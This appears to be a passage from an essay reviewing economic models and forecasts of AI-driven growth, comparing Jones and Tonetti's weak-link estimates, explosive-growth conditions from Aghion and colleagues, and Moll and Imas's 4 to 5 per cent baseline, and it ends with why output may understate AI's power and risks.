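Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an elasticity of 0.3. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, so on their formula even unlimited free software would make the country less than 1 per cent richer. If AI did all the work that people could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by just under a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, quotes a similar rise of 19 per cent when half of all inputs become free, which fits an elasticity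 of 0.2.

Jones and Tonetti's results seem surprisingly small partly because their calculation assumes that the office workers AI replaces produce nothing afterwards, whereas in the hundred-task example workers moved to the remaining tasks. If the office workers all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, twice as many people would be doing that work, and output would rise by about 48 per cent instead of a fifth. Even a 48 per cent rise is only about 20 years of ordinary growth. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, so the gain in the first decade would probably be between a fifth and 48 per cent.

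### How soon the last links could go

These calculations compare two economies at a single moment. Jones and Tonetti also simulated how growth would change over time if automation produced new ideas and those ideas led to more automation. They based the simulation on American industry since 1950. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from people to machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth since then, even though machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did.

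In one simulation, AI continues this history. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been at the old growth rate. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's May talk, growth in the faster simulation reaches 13 per cent.

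Jones and Tonetti call their figures preliminary. They asked ChatGPT when each industry had automated each task, a step they call "heroic measurement". When they halved the rate of task automation, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines had improved than people across private business fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. So the history behind their slow simulation is quite uncertain.

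They also assume that firms replace a worker as soon as a machine becomes equally cheap. The switch itself then saves nothing, and the benefits come later as the machine improves. With AI, firms might switch later. If the price of AI falls 13-fold a year and a firm takes two years to reorganise after AI matches the cost of its staff, the AI will cost less than a hundredth as much as the staff when the firm starts using it. The firm would get little benefit for two years and then a very large one all at once.

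*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) accepts much of this model but predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. It argues that once robots can do general labour as well as a typical person, human work is no longer the weak link, so the elasticity between tasks stops mattering much. It predicts such robots around 2030, whereas Jones's slow simulation implies the 2040s or later, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement about growth to this difference in timing.

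That is probably a fair account of where the two sides differ, but there is little evidence for the 2030 date. It relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which mostly concern software, and on the assumption that physical work will follow the same trend. Jones and Tonetti's examples of hard tasks include rewiring a renovated building and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. The blogger expects AI to be better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on, but concedes that care for dementia patients might take longer to automate.

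### What unlimited growth would take

Aghion and colleagues describe two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

A Type I explosion can happen if machines do all the work of producing goods and technology keeps improving. Today, a factory owner who keeps buying machines eventually has nobody to run them. If the machines run themselves, that problem disappears, and the stock of machines grows as fast as people can afford to add to it:

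growth of capital = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose that a country invests 20 per cent of its output, that 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year, and that £1 of capital produces 40p of output a year. These match the values in Jones and Tonetti's simulation. Capital then grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 per cent a year. Full automation therefore needn't bring fast growth immediately. If better technology doubled the output from each pound of capital, growth would rise to 11 per cent, and another doubling would take it to 27 per cent. (The 40p is what capital and workers now produce together, and nobody knows what robots would produce alone.)

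A Type II explosion can happen if machines also do all the research. More output pays for more machines, which find new ideas that raise output further. In the simplest version, technology follows the same equation as the fastest of the three growth paths described earlier, with the whole economy in place of AI software. Technology explodes only if each discovery makes later ones easier on balance, which AI can't guarantee. The paper compares research to fishing in a pond, where AI may be a better fisherman but can't add more fish.

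Growth can explode even if ideas get harder to find. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, they get much harder to find, but growth still explodes because each new idea improves the machines so much. Full automation isn't always necessary either. Aghion and colleagues find that if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, automating half of production and half of research can be enough, provided that ideas raise output strongly. Trammell pointed out that the last step of their original proof was wrong and supplied a correct one. If the elasticity is below one, every task has to be automated.

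The paper also considers an AI that improves its own intelligence without limit, which is closest to what Good had in mind. If physical tasks are essential, an intelligence explosion alone may raise output only modestly. For larger gains, the AI would also have to improve the physical tasks, some of which may have firm limits. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can get. The paper calls Moore's Law a possible "cautionary tale" because the gains in computing didn't make the economy grow faster.

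These results all come from mathematical models, and AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* warns against trusting growth models far outside the conditions they were built to explain. A simplification that is harmless at 2 per cent growth may be badly wrong at 200 per cent. The warning also applies to models with reassuring results. Jones and Tonetti fitted their simulation, which shows slow change, to decades in which people did nearly all the thinking, and AI would take it just as far outside those conditions.

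### An explosion in capability with growth of 4 or 5 per cent

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think that the explosion in capability is already happening, and cite the Navier–Stokes proof as evidence. Yet in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast.

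Moll and Imas are arguing against people at or near the AI companies. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more in the coming decade. Moll and Imas advise people to start with how rich they expect everyone to be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate that requires.

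| Yearly growth | Whose figure | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | American average per head for 150 years | 1.3 times |
| 4 to 5% | Moll and Imas | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| 10 to 15% | Amodei | 4.2 to 8.1 times |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 51 times |

On this view, even 4 or 5 per cent annual growth would be a remarkable success. Growth would also take time to speed up. If it stayed at 2 per cent for the first five years, it would have to average over 6 per cent for the next ten for the economy to double in 15 years.

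Sholto Douglas has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean that the economy would double every year, but it could also mean a few doublings over the decade. Three doublings would need growth of only 23 per cent a year, which is still far above Moll and Imas's baseline.

They accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth from AI, because machines that replace workers remove the shortage of workers. But they say that five things would all have to be true in practice:

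1. Automation is fast and spreads through the whole economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on the things that AI produces.
3. Somebody has the money to buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

The second condition connects their argument to Baumol's. If AI makes software and legal advice almost free, people may spend the savings on houses in good locations, live performances or care from another person. Those would become a larger share of the economy, and AI can do little to produce more of them. Quiggin's argument about the elasticity of demand leads to the same conclusion.

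The third condition is sufficient demand. A firm that could make ten times as much won't do so unless it expects to sell it. If AI takes over much of the work that now earns wages, demand will depend on how the owners of the AI spend or invest their income, and on how much of it governments tax and redistribute. An economy able to grow by 15 per cent a year could still fail to do so because customers had lost their jobs.

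The fifth condition may not be necessary. In the calculation above, an economy with fully automated production could grow by 11 per cent a year if people invested 40 per cent of their output instead of 20, or if each pound of capital produced twice as much as it does now, which ordinary progress might achieve. But full automation of production within 15 years is the most demanding version of the first condition, so dropping the fifth helps the optimists' case less than it seems to.

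Moll and Imas suggest that people in AI expect too much because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. A programmer whose job has changed completely in a year may forget how few people write code for a living. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant mathematics. Economists who have spent their careers studying 150 years of steady growth may be extrapolating too.

They have bet that American growth per head will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They could still win if growth reached 12 per cent in 2032, even though that would refute their claim that anything above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely. The bet also ends before Jones's fast simulation reaches its highest rates.

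Their case seems strong for the next ten years or so, because buildings, power stations and habits can't change as fast as software. It gets weaker towards the end of their 15 years, when AI may have had time to produce good robots. In the hundred-task example, the last years before full automation would be very different from the earlier ones, so ten years of 4 per cent growth would be poor evidence about what comes next.

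### Why output may be a poor measure of power

American growth of 2 per cent a year makes people about seven times as rich over a century. Fitting that growth into a decade, the second grade of godlike capability, would take about 22 per cent a year, which is more than Amodei predicts. If output is the test, Moll and Imas's baseline rules out that grade for the next 10 to 15 years. But science could make a century of progress in a decade without output growing as much.

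Benjamin Jones notes in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that business investment in computers is only about 4 per cent of GDP, even though computers are everywhere. Like artificial light, computing has become so cheap that the national accounts understate its importance.

The accounts also leave out much of what people would want from a very capable AI. GDP doesn't include the value of the Navier–Stokes proof to mathematics, for example. The Conversable Economist post raises the possibility that AI could give the average person several more decades of healthy life. Most people would probably choose that over a doubled income, but statisticians would record mainly what patients spent on the treatment, minus what they saved by being ill less.

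Military power depends even less on a technology's share of spending. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion over several years, less than 1 per cent of American economic output in 1945 alone. An AI that found a way into every other country's military networks could change the balance of power as abruptly as the atomic bombs did, and might cost far less.

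Charles Jones's essay explains why harm could come sooner than growth. Production depends on every link in a chain of tasks, but an attacker has to break only one. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, an AI that was superhuman only at software would add less than 1 per cent to output by making all software free. Somebody could use the same AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The weak links that slow the benefits would not prevent such attacks, which would need only narrow capabilities, the kind in which AI is improving fastest.

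Slow growth would still be evidence that AI was not fully godlike, because a godlike system could build the robots and power stations that the economy was waiting for. If growth stayed at 4 per cent for years alongside such a system, something else would have to explain it, such as a decision by its owners or a government not to use it. Slow growth would be unsurprising if AI beat every human expert but still had to wait for builders, patients and voters.
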